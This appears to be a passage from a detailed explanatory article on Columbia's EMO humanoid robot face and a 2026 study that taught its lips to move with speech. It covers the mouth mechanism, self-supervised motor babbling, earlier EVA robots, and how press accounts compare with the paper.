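# How Columbia's EMO robot face learned to move its lips with speech

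## EMO and the January 2026 study

EMO is a robotic head with a humanlike face of soft silicone, built by Hod Lipson's Creative Machines Lab at Columbia University as part of a long effort to give robots usable facial expressions. In January 2026, the lab reported that the face had learned to move its lips in time with speech and song. Earlier talking robots mostly opened and closed a jaw or used mouth movements that an engineer had designed in advance for each kind of sound. In *Learning realistic lip motions for humanoid face robots*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead recorded the robot's face in motion and trained software on the recordings, so nobody had to write a separate rule for each sound. In the team's tests on English sentences, the lips followed the speech more closely than they did with simpler methods. In ten languages outside the training data, the robot's errors stayed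 within the range of its errors in English, though the team did not test the simpler methods on those languages. The team calls the performance "far from perfect".

The paper has fifteen authors, nearly all of them at Columbia when they did the work. Yuhang Hu led the study for his PhD, and he and Lipson are the corresponding authors. *Science Robotics* received the manuscript on 7 March 2025, accepted it on 10 December and published it on 14 January 2026. The paper lists AheadForm, a company, as Hu's present address, and the authors declared no competing interests. The US National Science Foundation funded the study through its AI Institute for Dynamical Systems. Columbia Engineering's announcement on the day of publication, *A Robot Learns to Lip Sync* (2026), also lists a gift from Amazon to Columbia's AI institute, which does not appear in the paper's funding statement.

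Press reports, including New Atlas' *Lip-syncing robot watches your face to speak like you*, use the name EMO, but the paper and the announcement do not. The name comes from an earlier robot from the same lab. According to Columbia Engineering, that 2024 robot predicted a person's smile about 840 milliseconds before it appeared and smiled at the same time as the person.

### Sounds, mouth shapes and degrees of freedom

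A phoneme is a unit of speech sound that can turn one word into another. Replacing the /p/ in "pat" with /b/ makes "bat" (the slashes mark sounds, not letters). English has roughly 37 to 41 phonemes, depending on the dialect and how they are counted.

Speech has fewer visible mouth shapes than phonemes. The words "pat", "bat" and "mat" look the same on the lips because they differ only in what the throat and nose do. A viseme is a visible mouth shape, often one that several phonemes share. In *Phoneme-to-viseme mappings*, Bear and Harvey (2018) acknowledge that the term has no precise definition, but offer a working one, "a set of phonemes which have identical appearance on the lips". The table in *Interpreting the Role of Visemes in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2025) has thirteen mouth shapes for English and a fourteenth for silence, with /b/, /p/ and /m/ in one group and /f/ and /v/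 in another. Most such tables group the consonants the same way but differ on the vowels. Hu and colleagues sorted EMO's mouth shapes into twelve groups.

A dozen or so lip shapes cover the language, which makes a robot builder's job easier, but some of them leave little room for error. Both lips close to make the bilabial sounds /b/, /p/ and /m/, and a viewer can easily see any gap between them.

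Showing the right lip shape as each sound arrives is also not enough, because speakers ready their lips early. *Lip-Reading*, a research review by Battista, Collesei and colleagues (2025), reports that the mouth leads the voice by 100 to 300 milliseconds. In "blue", for instance, the lips can start to round for the vowel during the consonants. The right mouth position therefore depends on the surrounding sounds as well as the current one.

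The shapes a robot can form depend on its degrees of freedom, the independent directions in which it can move. A drawer has one because it only moves in and out, and a computer mouse sliding on a desk without turning has two. EMO's mouth has ten, while a robot that moves only its jaw has one. A jaw alone is enough for "ah" but not for "oo", because rounding the lips requires the corners of the mouth to move in and forward.

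### Why viewers notice mouths

People use lip movements to work out what they are hearing, usually without knowing it. McGurk and MacDonald (1976), in *Hearing lips and seeing voices*, showed adults a film of a young woman whose lips formed "ga" while the soundtrack repeated "ba". The viewers reported hearing "da". When the lips formed "ba" and the soundtrack repeated "ga", most of them reported "bagba" or "gaba". They identified the syllables correctly when they listened to the soundtrack alone. Psychologists now call the illusion the McGurk effect.

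The McGurk effect varies more than that first report suggests. In *The McGurk effect is similar in native Mandarin Chinese and American English*, Magnotti, Basu Mallick and colleagues (2025) tested 307 people in China and the United States on nine clips. The illusion occurred 48% of the time in the Chinese group and 44% in the American group, but some people never experienced it and others always did. Rates also varied by clip, from 14% to 83%.

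A robot can easily produce something close to the original mismatch. Lips close for "ba" and stay open for "ga", so a robot that plays a "b" through its speaker without closing its lips presents viewers with much the same conflict. Lipson named "B" as one of the sounds that gave the team particular trouble. The faces in these experiments were all human, however, so the results don't show whether a silicone mouth would change what people hear as much.

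Visible lips also help people understand speech, especially when the sound is poor. In *Stereoelectroencephalography Reveals Neural Signatures of Multisensory Integration*, Zhang, Magnotti and colleagues (2025) asked 42 epilepsy patients to repeat single words. Accuracy was 92% with clear sound and 59% with added noise. Showing the speaker's face raised accuracy in noise to 78%, and every patient did better with the face. With clear sound, the face added only four points. Accuracy with silent video was 36%.

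Columbia Engineering's announcement opens with the claim that almost half of our attention in face-to-face conversation goes to lip motion, and the paper's abstract has nearly the same line. The source cited in the paper does not support the claim in that form. In the body of the paper, Hu and colleagues give a figure of about 50 to 55% of gaze time in noisy surroundings, citing a 1998 eye-tracking experiment. In that experiment, ten people watched video recordings of someone delivering a monologue, with party noise mixed in at various levels. *Stable eye versus mouth preference in a live speech-processing task* reports that viewers looked at the mouth 55% of the time when the noise was high and 35% when it was low. "The mouth" here included the whole lower part of the face. So "almost half" fits people trying to follow a recording over loud party noise, and the experiment did not test conversation.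 Nautilus' *The Quest for the Perfect Lip-Synching Robot* kept the qualification and wrote of "up to half the time" in loud settings.

Better evidence for ordinary conversation comes from *Using dual eye tracking to uncover personal gaze patterns during social interaction* (Rogers, Speelman and colleagues, 2018), in which pairs of people wore eye-tracking glasses while getting acquainted. While listening, participants spent 34% of their face-directed gaze on the partner's mouth and 43% on the eyes. While speaking, they spent 29% on the mouth and 48% on the eyes. They also looked away from the face for about a tenth of the time they spent listening, so they looked at the mouth for a little under a third of that time. These are averages, and some participants looked almost entirely at the eyes while others looked almost entirely at the mouth.

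The part of the claim about noise does carry over to live conversation. In *Speech, movement, and gaze behaviours during dyadic conversation in noise* (Hadley, Brimijoin and Whitmer, 2019), thirty people with an average age of 61 talked in pairs while the background noise varied between 54 and 78 decibels. As the noise rose, listeners looked less at their partner's eyes and more at the mouth. *Adaptions in eye-movement behavior during face-to-face communication in noise* (Slomianka, May and Dau, 2025) found that young Danes talking in groups of three looked at one another more often when the room was loud.

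Gaze is only a rough measure of attention. *Stable eye versus mouth preference* also cites an experiment in which people recognised words about equally well as long as their gaze stayed within ten degrees of the centre of the speaker's mouth. Someone who looks a robot in the eye may therefore still take in its lips. That possibility and the results on noisy speech are better reasons for good lip movement than the "almost half" figure.

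### An animated mouth and a physical one

Computer animators have been able to make lips move convincingly for some time. An animated character's face is a mesh, a net of points covering the shape of a head. To round the lips, a program changes the positions of the points around the mouth. The points have no weight, so they can move any distance between two frames, and they can pass through the teeth unless the software prevents it. The mesh is also what the paper calls differentiable, which means that a program can calculate how any small change in the controls will alter the face, and use the result to work back from a desired picture to the controls that produce it.

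EMO's designers had no such calculation to rely on. Motors take time to start and stop. The elastic skin pulls back on them, and because it connects the whole face, the effect of one motor depends on where the others have already pulled. Parts can collide. Some mouth shapes are difficult or impossible to reach, and movements may lag behind commands. Columbia Engineering adds that the motors have to be tiny, numerous, fast and silent.

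According to Battista and colleagues, the mouth's opening and the voice's loudness rise and fall together two to seven times a second. At the fastest rate, the lips have about a seventh of a second to open and close.

Hu and colleagues handled this with a self-model, a learned model of how a robot's motor commands change its body or appearance. They recorded the face under many different commands and trained a neural network to relate the commands to the face's appearance, rather than writing equations for stretched silicone.

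### From a sentence to a moving face

A neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another, using many adjustable numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so is the output. During training, the computer processes an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over thousands of examples. EMO's examples were video frames of the robot's face, each paired with its motor command, so the recordings already contained the right answers and no person had to supply them. The authors therefore call the method self-supervised.

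Images are hard to learn from because a single video frame contains many thousands of numbers, most of which have little to do with speech. EMO's software therefore includes a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each frame into just 16 numbers, called its latent vector, and then rebuilds the picture from them. The rebuilt picture can be accurate only if the latent vector preserves what varies from frame to frame, such as how wide the mouth is open. The 16 numbers don't come with labels such as "mouth open" or "upper teeth showing", but mouths that look alike tend to have similar vectors, so a computer can judge how well two mouths match by comparing their vectors.

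A text-to-speech program first turns a written sentence, perhaps from a chatbot such as ChatGPT, into audio. Wav2Lip, a pretrained program that alters the mouth in a video to fit a sound recording, then uses the audio to make a target video of EMO's own face speaking the sentence. The VAE turns the video's frames into latent vectors. A second network, the facial action transformer (FAT), combines these vectors with the robot's most recent motor commands to work out the next commands. The motors carry them out, moving the silicone lips as the audio plays. No step after the sentence is written requires understanding what it means.

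Columbia Engineering's account differs from the paper's. In its announcement, the researchers first put the robot in front of a mirror, where it made thousands of random faces and learned what its motors did, and then had it watch hours of YouTube videos of people talking and singing. Reuters' *Columbia engineers teach robot to lip-sync by watching itself and humans* (2026) repeated this version, and the Creative Machines Lab's project page lists an *Independent* headline about the YouTube videos. The paper describes a camera instead of a mirror and Wav2Lip instead of YouTube, and Nautilus followed the paper. The mirror and the YouTube videos are best read as a popular account of the work. The sections on self-observation and on the target video compare them with the paper.

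## The motors, skin and lips, and the faces that came before

Columbia Engineering says EMO's face has 26 motors. The paper by Hu and colleagues doesn't give that number and describes only the mouth in detail. The mouth has ten degrees of freedom: two at each corner, three in the upper lip, two in the lower lip and one in the jaw. If each of the ten has its own motor, sixteen motors remain for the rest of the head, and neither source lists them. The Debrief quoted Lipson describing the motors as "scattered under the robot's face", where they are used for smiling and other gestures as well as speech.

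### How the mouth moves

The motors are servos, which turn to a commanded angle and hold it. Rigid links run from them to small connectors on the inside of the silicone skin, so when a motor turns, a patch of skin moves with it.

One motor with one simple linkage can only move its patch of skin back and forth along a single path. The corners of the mouth need to move in more ways, because people draw them back for "ee", bring them forward for "oo" and raise them for a smile. Hu and colleagues therefore stacked two motors at each corner. Together, the motors can move the corner anywhere within a small flat area, and can both retract and protrude it.

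They do not explain how the links between the two motors fit together, but *Automated Synthesis of Facial Mechanisms for Conversational Animatronic Robots* (2026) shows one way to do it in a more recent face. Each mouth corner on that face uses a five-bar linkage, a closed loop of five rigid pieces, one of which is the fixed frame. In the usual form of this linkage, two motors turn the pieces next to the frame, and the last two pieces meet at a joint that holds the corner of the lip. When both motors turn the same way, the joint swings sideways. When they turn opposite ways, it moves towards the frame or away from it. Combining these movements lets the joint reach the points in between. The same face uses four-bar linkages to move the upper and lower lips up and down.

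EMO's upper and lower lips also move up and down independently of each other. The upper lip's connector turns outward as it descends, so lowering the lip also pushes it into a pout. The lower lip's connector tips outward as the lip rises, but it has no motor for this. Instead, a free pivot lets it follow the soft skin.

The second /m/ in "mama", one of the words the team tested, shows how the parts work together. Hu and colleagues do not spell out the order of events, so the sequence here is inferred from their description of the parts. The mouth is open for the vowel before the /m/. The jaw rises and brings the lower lip up, the lower-lip motors lift the lip further, and the upper lip comes down to meet it. Hu and colleagues also credit the two-way movement of the mouth's corners with helping the lips to seal tightly. These movements then reverse for the second vowel. When the team trained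 the software, they gave special weight to three motors, one each for the upper lip, the lower lip and the jaw, because these control whether the mouth shuts.

The /w/ in "between", another of the test words, requires the lips to form a small round opening without touching. The corners move forward and towards each other, which narrows the mouth. The upper lip comes down and turns outward, the lower lip rises and turns outward, and the jaw stays nearly shut. The vowel in "blue" needs much the same shape, but the robot has to hold it for longer. Lipson said both "B" and "W" gave the team trouble, even with this mechanism.

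### Cables and rigid links

Many robot faces use cables instead of links. A cable can only pull the skin toward the hole where it enters the skull. To move the skin back, the motor lets out cable and the silicone recovers its shape, unless a second cable pulls the other way. EMO's rigid links can push the skin as well as pull it, so its motors can press the lips together for /m/. For /w/, they can push the corners of the lips forward, which a cable running back into the skull cannot do.

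Hu and colleagues seem to overstate the problem slightly when they call pull-only movement a "fundamental limitation" of traditional cable-driven designs. Human muscles can only pull too, but people can pucker their lips because muscle fibres circle the mouth and tighten like a drawstring. Cables in a similar layout could in principle do the same. *A Face Robot which Imitates Human Musculoskeletal Skin System and Its Evaluation* (2026) describes a robot that takes this approach, with 65 wire-driven muscles under a silicone skin, intended to reproduce 47 catalogued facial movements. The limitation is better described as having few cables, all of which lead straight back into the head.

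Links also have the disadvantage of taking up space. The same work on the 65-muscle face gives this as a reason for using wires, since rigid parts have to fit inside a face-sized volume, which restricts how many independent movements a designer can include and where they can go. The designers of *Morpheus* (2025), a face that combines both methods, similarly found cables flexible and compact, and rigid drives more reliable, able to bear more load and better at following a set path. They used strings for the nose and cheeks and rigid parts for the rest of the face, including the mouth. This looks like the right division for speech, because a mouth has to return to the same closed position for every /b/ or /m/.

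### The skin, the eyes and the base

The skin is a removable sheet of soft silicone. The team superglued connectors to it, and magnets hold these to four mechanical holders on the robot, presumably one for each lip and one for each corner of the mouth. Someone can pull the skin off to repair or replace it, and the magnets line up the next one.

Quick removal also helped the team design the mouth. Soft material behaves too unpredictably for an engineer to draw the right mechanism at the first attempt, so the team had to keep adjusting positions until the mouth formed realistic shapes. On a cable-driven face, each adjustment also means finding the cords' zero point again, the length at which a cord is taut but not yet pulling.

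The magnets' precision also matters for the software. EMO's networks learned which command produces which face from recordings, which are a good guide only if the skin sits where it did during filming. Hu and colleagues report no test of the trained system after a change of skin.

*Articulated Humanoid Head for a Robot Receptionist Capable of Natural Human Interaction* (2026) describes a removable face held by magnets only where the head is rigid. Snap fasteners hold the skin where it has to stretch and move, so that it stays attached during motion. EMO uses magnets at the lips, which are among the parts of the face that move most. A magnet detaches if pulled hard enough, and Hu and colleagues do not give a figure for how much force theirs can withstand.

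Each eyeball contains a high-resolution colour camera, which lets the robot see the person in front of it and track their gaze. The lip-sync method does not use these cameras. For training, a separate camera in front of the robot filmed its mouth. The head also has a microphone and a speaker. Small computers in the base control the motors, so commands do not have to travel to a distant server and back.

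### Forty sounds and twelve shapes

Hu and colleagues designed the mouth to form the shapes for 24 consonants and 16 vowels, roughly the full set of English sounds, and sorted these shapes into twelve groups. The mouth shows its upper teeth for /h/, /l/ and /n/, bites the lower lip for /f/ and /v/, and pouts for /w/ and /r/. For typical lip positions, they cite a web page on the Preston Blair phoneme series, a chart of mouth drawings for animators.

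An animator's chart is a sensible guide for a machine that only has to look right, and it explains some groupings that would seem odd in a phonetics textbook, such as /h/, /l/ and /n/. The lips matter little in making these sounds. The tongue makes /l/ and /n/, and for /h/ the lips mostly take the shape of the vowel that follows. But the three can look alike, with the lips parted and some teeth showing.

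To show that the mouth meets this target, Hu and colleagues present still pictures of the robot forming key sounds, including /p/, /b/, /m/, /u/ and /o/. These show that the mouth can reach each shape given enough time, but speech also requires it to get there quickly. The paper doesn't report how quickly, how far or how forcefully the lips can move. The tests with words and sentences are better evidence of speed.

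The twelve groups are a guide for the hardware. While the robot talks, its software calculates motor positions continuously rather than choosing among twelve poses, so the mouth can also take all the positions in between.

### From EVA to the 2026 mouth

The lab's first face of this kind, EVA, was a student project. According to Columbia Engineering, Zanwar Faraj, then an undergraduate, led the students who built its machinery several years before the university publicised it in 2021. *Facially expressive humanoid robotic face* (Faraj, Selamet and colleagues, 2020) gives the full plans so that other researchers can build their own, and puts the cost of the parts at about $900. The motors were hobby servos at $3.60 each, and most of the structure was made on a desktop 3D printer. For comparison, the paper lists a price of $165,000 for Geminoid DK, a realistic android from a Japanese laboratory.

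EVA had 25 motors: twelve for the skin, two for the jaw, five for the eyes and eyelids, and six for the neck. Each skin motor pulled two steel wires that ran through Teflon tubes to matching points on the left and right of the face, so EVA could not raise one corner of its mouth without the other. The wires could shift the skin by up to 15 millimetres.

The designers chose those points to express emotion. They worked from the Facial Action Coding System, which numbers the basic movements of the human face, and picked the movements they needed for joy, sadness, surprise, anger, fear and disgust. They did not use codes 18 and 22, for puckering and funnelling the lips, so EVA lacked the movements for a convincing "oo" whatever software ran it. EVA talked only by opening and closing its jaw in time with a synthetic voice, and Faraj and colleagues wrote that the timing needed work.

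The team put much of its effort into the skin. They tried latex and a rubbery 3D-printed material, but both were too stiff. They settled on soft silicone, cast about two millimetres thick and dyed blue so that people would see at once that it was artificial. On an early skull that did not match the mask, the face caved in when the wires pulled, so they shaped the final skull and mask from the same profile. They fixed the wires to the silicone with glue and strips of cloth. Students who later rebuilt parts of the robot report in *The Building of the Eva Face* that wires attached directly to the skin dented it, and that a layer of gauze spread the force. Even with the gauze, the students, who used cotton threads instead of steel wires, got satisfactory movement only around the eyes.

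Faraj and colleagues acknowledged EVA's remaining faults. The jaw opened only about 15 degrees because stretching the mask took so much force. The motors were loud enough to distract a listener. EVA also had no camera or microphone, so it could not react to anyone.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) dealt with some of these problems in the next version, EVA 2.0, described in *Smile Like You Mean It*. They redesigned the skull to give the parts more room and hold the skin more closely. Nylon cords run through vinyl tubes replaced the steel wires, so that the skin moved in proportion to the motor's turn. This makes a face easier to control, because a small change in a command produces a small change in the skin. The jaw now opened to 20 degrees. Ten motors moved the skin, each still pulling a matching pair of points, and the team again released the design. They filmed the robot trying random expressions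 and trained networks on the images to control the face.

The 2024 EMO was a larger change. Its face had 26 actuators (motors and other devices that produce movement), according to the university's announcement, *Robot, can you say ‘Cheese’?* (Evarts, 2024). *Human-robot facial coexpression* (2024), the paper on that robot, also lists 26 degrees of freedom. That is only one more than EVA's 25, but six of EVA's motors moved the neck and only fourteen moved the skin and jaw. Magnets now held the skin on, which made it easier to swap and maintain, and cameras in the pupils let the robot see, which EVA could not. Like EVA 2.0, the 2024 EMO learned to control its face from recordings of random movements. Its published task was smiling, though, and Evarts reported that the team was still working on adding speech.

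The 2026 mouth was designed for speech. Hu and colleagues blame the poor lip movement of traditional face robots on too few degrees of freedom and on cables, citing the papers on their own earlier robots, EVA and EVA 2.0. The new mouth has separate motors for its left and right corners, whereas EVA used one motor for both, and its links can push the lips as well as pull them. The university gives the same total of 26 motors in 2024 and 2026, so the number of motors alone does not explain the better lip movement, which depends on where the motors act and in which directions they can move the skin.

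EVA is still the easier robot to copy. For the 2026 study, Hu and colleagues released their data, code and trained model, but they do not mention plans for the head or give its cost. The makers of the receptionist head adapted the mould from EVA's plans to cast their own silicone skin.

### Where the hardware limits speech

The paper does not describe a tongue for EMO. For many sounds a viewer would not notice, because the tongue is hidden behind the teeth. But the tip of the tongue often shows between the teeth in "th" sounds, and it can be visible in /l/ as it rises behind the upper teeth. The test words included "father" and "brother". EMO's lips can part to the right degree for the "th" in each, but it lacks the tongue that makes the sound, and more training would not fix that.

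The skin also resists the motors, in EMO as it did in EVA. To let EVA's jaw open wider, Faraj and colleagues had suggested stronger motors, a thinner mask or a weight on the jaw to stretch the skin in advance. But stronger motors are usually bigger, a thinner mask may show the shape of the parts beneath it, and a heavier jaw takes longer to lift, when a /b/ allows only a fraction of a second.

Hu and colleagues list extra degrees of freedom first among possible improvements to the system, provided they are added "in the appropriate ways". They do not say which movements they would add. Adding degrees of freedom means fitting more links into a space the size of a human face, a difficulty that led others back to cables. The robot in *Realistic Lip Motion Generation Based on 3D Dynamic Viseme and Coarticulation Modeling* (2026) has 14 degrees of freedom around the mouth, four more than EMO,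 and its head uses both links and cables.

More motors would also give the software more to learn. If each motor had just five positions, ten motors would allow about 9.8 million combinations and fourteen about 6.1 billion. No one could film every combination, so a robot has to learn its own face from a small sample.

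## Learning the face by watching it move

An engineer can calculate the position of a rigid robot arm from the lengths of its parts and the angles of its joints. No such simple formula exists for EMO's stretchy skin, so the software has to learn from examples which motor positions produce which facial appearance.

### Forward and inverse self-models

Imagine a mouth with only two motors. One lowers the jaw and the other draws the corners of the mouth inward. A camera films the mouth while the motors move, and a program measures each picture. Four of the recordings might look like this (the numbers are invented):

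| Jaw motor | Corner motor | Height of opening | Width of mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0 mm | 50 mm |
| 10° | 0° | 12 mm | 48 mm |
| 0° | 10° | 0 mm | 40 mm |
| 10° | 10° | 9 mm | 36 mm |

If the two motors acted independently, we could calculate the fourth row from the first three. Lowering the jaw adds 12 mm of height and removes 2 mm of width, and drawing in the corners removes another 10 mm of width, so the mouth would be 12 mm high and 38 mm wide. It is actually smaller because each motor pulls on skin that the other has already stretched. With ten motors, there are so many interactions that writing them all out would be impractical.

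A forward self-model predicts the face's appearance from a motor command. Given 10° and 10°, it predicts an opening 9 mm high and a mouth 36 mm wide. An inverse self-model predicts the command from the appearance, so given a picture of that mouth, it outputs 10° and 10°. The same recordings can train either model. A talking robot needs an inverse model because it starts with the mouth shape that a sound requires and has to find the motor positions.

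The inverse direction is also harder, because several commands can produce the same appearance. Once the lips are touching, raising the jaw further presses them together but barely changes the picture. A mouth like EMO's can also close mainly with the jaw or mainly with the lips. A network trained on both solutions tends to output something in between, and with soft skin, the midpoint between two commands that close the mouth may leave it slightly open. Hu and colleagues give EMO's network the two preceding commands along with the desired appearance, which should favour solutions close to the motors' current position.

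### Motor babbling

Motor babbling means making random movements and recording the results, much as babies babble before they talk. At the start of the 2026 study, EMO had no commands for speech. A program sent random commands to the face while a colour camera filmed it. Each moment *t* gave a pair (*X*, *A*), where *X* is the camera image and *A* is the motor command.

The movements were probably less random than the word "babbling" suggests. Hu and colleagues describe random movements first, followed by four rounds in which the software picked out commands suited to speech. They report that the recorded movements included opening, closing, protruding and retracting the lips, as well as combinations that resemble rounded vowels and other speech sounds. The team trained the networks on 20,000 real frames, which seem to come at least partly from the later rounds, since the paper describes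 them as "distributed according to typical speech patterns". It does not give the number of frames from the first, purely random stage.

At 30 frames a second, twenty thousand frames would be only about eleven minutes of video, though the paper doesn't report the recording time. Ten motors with just five positions each allow 9.8 million combinations, and the recordings could include at most one in 490 of them. The network has to estimate the rest. It can do this because similar commands usually produce similar faces, and because speech uses only a small share of the faces the robot could make.

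The camera's position is less clear. It is described as "front-facing" in the paper's text but as a "side-view camera for 3D lip shape data" in the caption to the method diagram. The difference matters for sounds such as /w/. From the front, lips that push forward look much like lips that only draw together, but a camera to one side shows how far they stick out.

### Four earlier self-models

Lipson was working on self-models long before EMO. In 2006, he and two colleagues at Cornell University reported on a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints, whose software had to work out how the robot's parts were connected. The software kept 15 candidate models of the body and searched for the movement on which their predictions differed most. The robot made that movement, its tilt sensors recorded the result, and the software revised the candidates. After 16 movements, the software had found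 the correct layout in 13 of 30 trials. With random movements, it did so in 7 or 8 of 30. After the researchers removed part of a leg, the software's estimate of the leg's new length was off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 4.6 cm or more with random movements.

Those results are a reason not to rely on random babbling alone. The 2006 robot had only 16 movements to learn from, so each one had to be informative. EMO's team could easily record thousands of frames, but it also ended up steering the movements towards speech.

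The 2006 software inferred the body's shape from tilt readings, whereas Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) used pictures in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*. Five depth cameras, which measure distance as well as colour, recorded a robot arm in 7,888 random poses. This took more than 17 hours, at about eight seconds a pose. The resulting forward model takes the arm's joint angles and any point in space, and estimates how far that point is from the robot's surface. It was accurate to about one per cent of the arm's workspace. In a simulated test, a planning program used the model to find 95 paths around an obstacle, and the arm followed 92 of them without a collision.

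A forward model can also solve the inverse problem by trial and error. To make the arm touch a ball, the software repeatedly adjusted the joint angles until the predicted body met the target, which took about three seconds on average. But to speak at 30 frames a second, the robot needs a new mouth position every 0.033 seconds, so it makes sense to train an inverse model that solves the problem in one step.

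Software can search faster if it considers fewer options. Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, put a camera on a walking robot with twelve motors and pointed it at the ground. A neural network used five recent images and a proposed command to predict how the body would move and turn. The computer compared 100 candidate commands and chose the best about five times a second, which was fast enough for slow walking but would be too slow for talking.

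In the same experiment, the researchers replaced one of the robot's legs with a shortened one, and the robot veered to the right because its self-model still described the old body. About 30 minutes of babbling with the damaged leg produced 7,000 new steps of data. After retraining on these, the robot could walk forward again. A short session of new recordings might likewise be enough to correct EMO's model after a repair such as replacing its skin.

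The fourth system's equipment is the most similar to EMO's. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) replaced the five depth cameras with a single ordinary camera, which took 12,000 small pictures of a four-jointed arm. They used 10,000 of them to develop the model, which takes up 333 kilobytes, compared with 1.1 megabytes for the five-camera version. Journals published this work and the walking-robot study in 2025, and the EMO paper cites all four systems when it introduces its own self-model.

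However, an arm is easier to photograph than a talking mouth. The arm's camera took each picture only once the joints were within half a degree of their commanded angles, so every image showed a settled pose. Lips rarely settle during speech, and a camera filming continuously may capture the skin before it has finished responding to the latest command. EMO's designers therefore had to deal with timing, a problem the arm's designers could largely avoid.

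### How EVA 2.0 and the 2024 EMO learned expressions

The lab had already used babbling on robot faces. For EVA 2.0, Chen and colleagues limited each of the ten skin motors to five positions, chose positions at random 16,000 times, and photographed the robot's face each time. They wanted the robot to copy a person's expression, but had no recordings that paired human faces with motor commands. Making such pairs by hand would have meant posing the robot to match each photograph of a person.

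The researchers got around this in two stages. A program first marked 53 landmarks on the person's face, such as points along the lips and eyebrows, and rescaled them to fit EVA's proportions. One network used the landmarks to generate an image of EVA making the same expression. A second network, the inverse model, predicted the motor positions that would produce it. Both networks learned only from the babbling data. The robot could respond to a new face within 0.18 seconds.

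With real photographs of EVA, the inverse model predicted the right motor position 76% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Accuracy fell to 55% with images generated by the first network, partly because generated faces differ slightly from the real photographs used to train the inverse model. EMO has the same difficulty because its target video is also computer-generated.

The 55% is less impressive beside the alternatives the team tested. A single network that went straight from landmarks to motors reached 53%, and looking up the recorded face with the nearest landmarks reached 49%. Chen and colleagues conclude that splitting the task in two was "a prudent design choice", though it beat the single network by only about two percentage points.

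A copied expression also always comes late. The software has to analyse a person's smile before the motors can turn, and by the time the robot smiles back, the moment may have passed. *Human-robot facial coexpression* argues that delayed mimicry looks disingenuous, and the 2024 EMO was an attempt to remove the delay by predicting the smile.

That robot also used two networks. According to Hu and colleagues' notes to *Data and trained models for: Human-robot facial co-expression* (2024), the first took nine successive video frames of a person's face, each reduced to 113 landmarks, and predicted the landmarks of the coming expression. The second was an inverse self-model that turned the predicted landmarks into motor commands. Like EVA's, it learned from the robot's babbling in front of a camera. The team limited the babbling to symmetrical expressions because they thought these would cover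 most situations and allow a smaller model.

The predicting network learned from nearly 800 videos of people, according to Science News' *This robot can tell when you’re about to smile — and smile back*. On average, the robot detected a smile about 839 milliseconds before it appeared, which gave the motors time to move. In tests on other videos, it predicted the correct expression and made it at the same time as the person more than 70% of the time.

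The 2026 study dropped the network that predicts smiles, since a robot that speaks its own sentences doesn't have to predict what comes next. It kept the babbling and the inverse self-model. The main change was to represent the face with whole images, compressed by the VAE, instead of landmarks, which trace outlines and miss details such as whether the teeth are showing.

### A mirror or a camera?

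Columbia Engineering's account of the 2026 babbling includes a mirror, but the paper describes only a camera. The announcement compares the robot to "a child making faces in a mirror for the first time" and says it learned to use all 26 motors this way. Hu and colleagues describe motor commands for the lips, the jaw and the corners of the mouth.

Earlier accounts of the lab's work compared the way its robots learn to looking in a mirror. Evarts wrote in 2024 that the researchers put the robot in front of a camera, and that it learned "much the way humans practice facial expressions by looking in the mirror". Science News made the same comparison. The paper on the single-camera arm opens with a drawing of a robot looking into a mirror, captioned "an illustrative representation of our foundational concept". The experiment itself used a camera placed a metre from the arm.

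The 2026 announcement most likely turned a familiar comparison into a literal description. The team may still have used a mirror for a demonstration or filming, and the published interviews don't rule that out. Live Science's *Creepy humanoid robot face learned to move its lips more accurately*, for example, repeats the mirror story, but its quotations from Lipson and Hu come from the announcement and don't describe the equipment.

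A mirror would make little difference to the learning. It would show the same face with left and right reversed, and a camera would still have to record the reflection. But the word "mirror" can mislead readers, because a creature in front of one has to discover that the face it sees is its own. EMO's software never had to do this, since the team had paired every image with the robot's own command before training began.

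The announcement's other puzzling term is "vision-to-action" language model, which it abbreviates to VLA. In robotics, VLA usually means vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and an instruction in words, such as "pick up the cup", and produces movements. EMO's lip-sync networks receive no instructions. A text-to-speech program turns the words to be spoken into sound, and Wav2Lip uses the sound to make the target video, before the self-model does anything.

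"Vision-to-action" fairly describes an inverse self-model, which takes in images and outputs motor commands, but "language model" does not. The label may come from the FAT, which is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A transformer can process any kind of sequence, and this one processes mouth images and motor positions. Hu and colleagues do not use the term VLA.

### Self-models and self-awareness

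Some of the lab's papers use stronger language than "self-model". Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues use the phrases "self-aware motion planning" and "internal belief", the latter for what the robot believes about its body. Hu, Lin and Lipson call the ability to predict one's own movements a step towards self-awareness, and discuss the few species, including chimpanzees and orangutans, that recognise themselves in mirrors. They also warn that robots are still cognitively limited compared with living beings. The 2026 paper is more restrained, and the word "self-awareness" appears only in a test sentence that ChatGPT wrote for EMO to speak, in which self-awareness is limited to "organic life forms".

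EMO's self-model is a set of weights that computes the next commands from a compressed image of the desired mouth and the last two commands. Nothing in it identifies the face as EMO's own. If the team had filmed a different robot and recorded that robot's commands, the same program would have learned that robot's face instead.

Researchers who build robots to study the human sense of self divide it into several abilities. *Synthesizing the temporal self* treats the sense of agency as the ability to predict the sensory effects of one's own movements. Body ownership could come from predicting signals from inside the body, and self-recognition from predicting the sights and sounds one causes. The lab's models of arms and legs meet the first definition in a narrow sense, since they predict what a command will do to the body. EMO's inverse model works in the opposite direction, so it doesn't meet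 that definition on its own. Meeting all three definitions still wouldn't show that a robot has experiences, because they concern only what a system can predict.

Experiments can test whether a robot recognizes itself. *Building a robotic self* describes a robot that learns to predict what its camera should see after each command. If the prediction matches the image in a mirror, the movement was probably the robot's own, and a large error suggests that something else moved. *Prerequisites for an Artificial Self* reports similar work with a humanoid robot, in which prediction errors helped distinguish events the robot caused from those caused by others. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) also treats telling self from other as a separate problem from learning to control a body.

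A comparable test for EMO would be to place it opposite a mirror, then opposite a second EMO making different faces, and check whether its software could tell which face was its own. Hu and colleagues report no such test, and the lip-sync system as they describe it could not pass one, because while EMO talks, its software uses the commands it has already sent but no image of the real face. If a magnet came loose and half the upper lip stopped moving, the motors would keep moving as before.

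## Turning speech into a target video of the mouth

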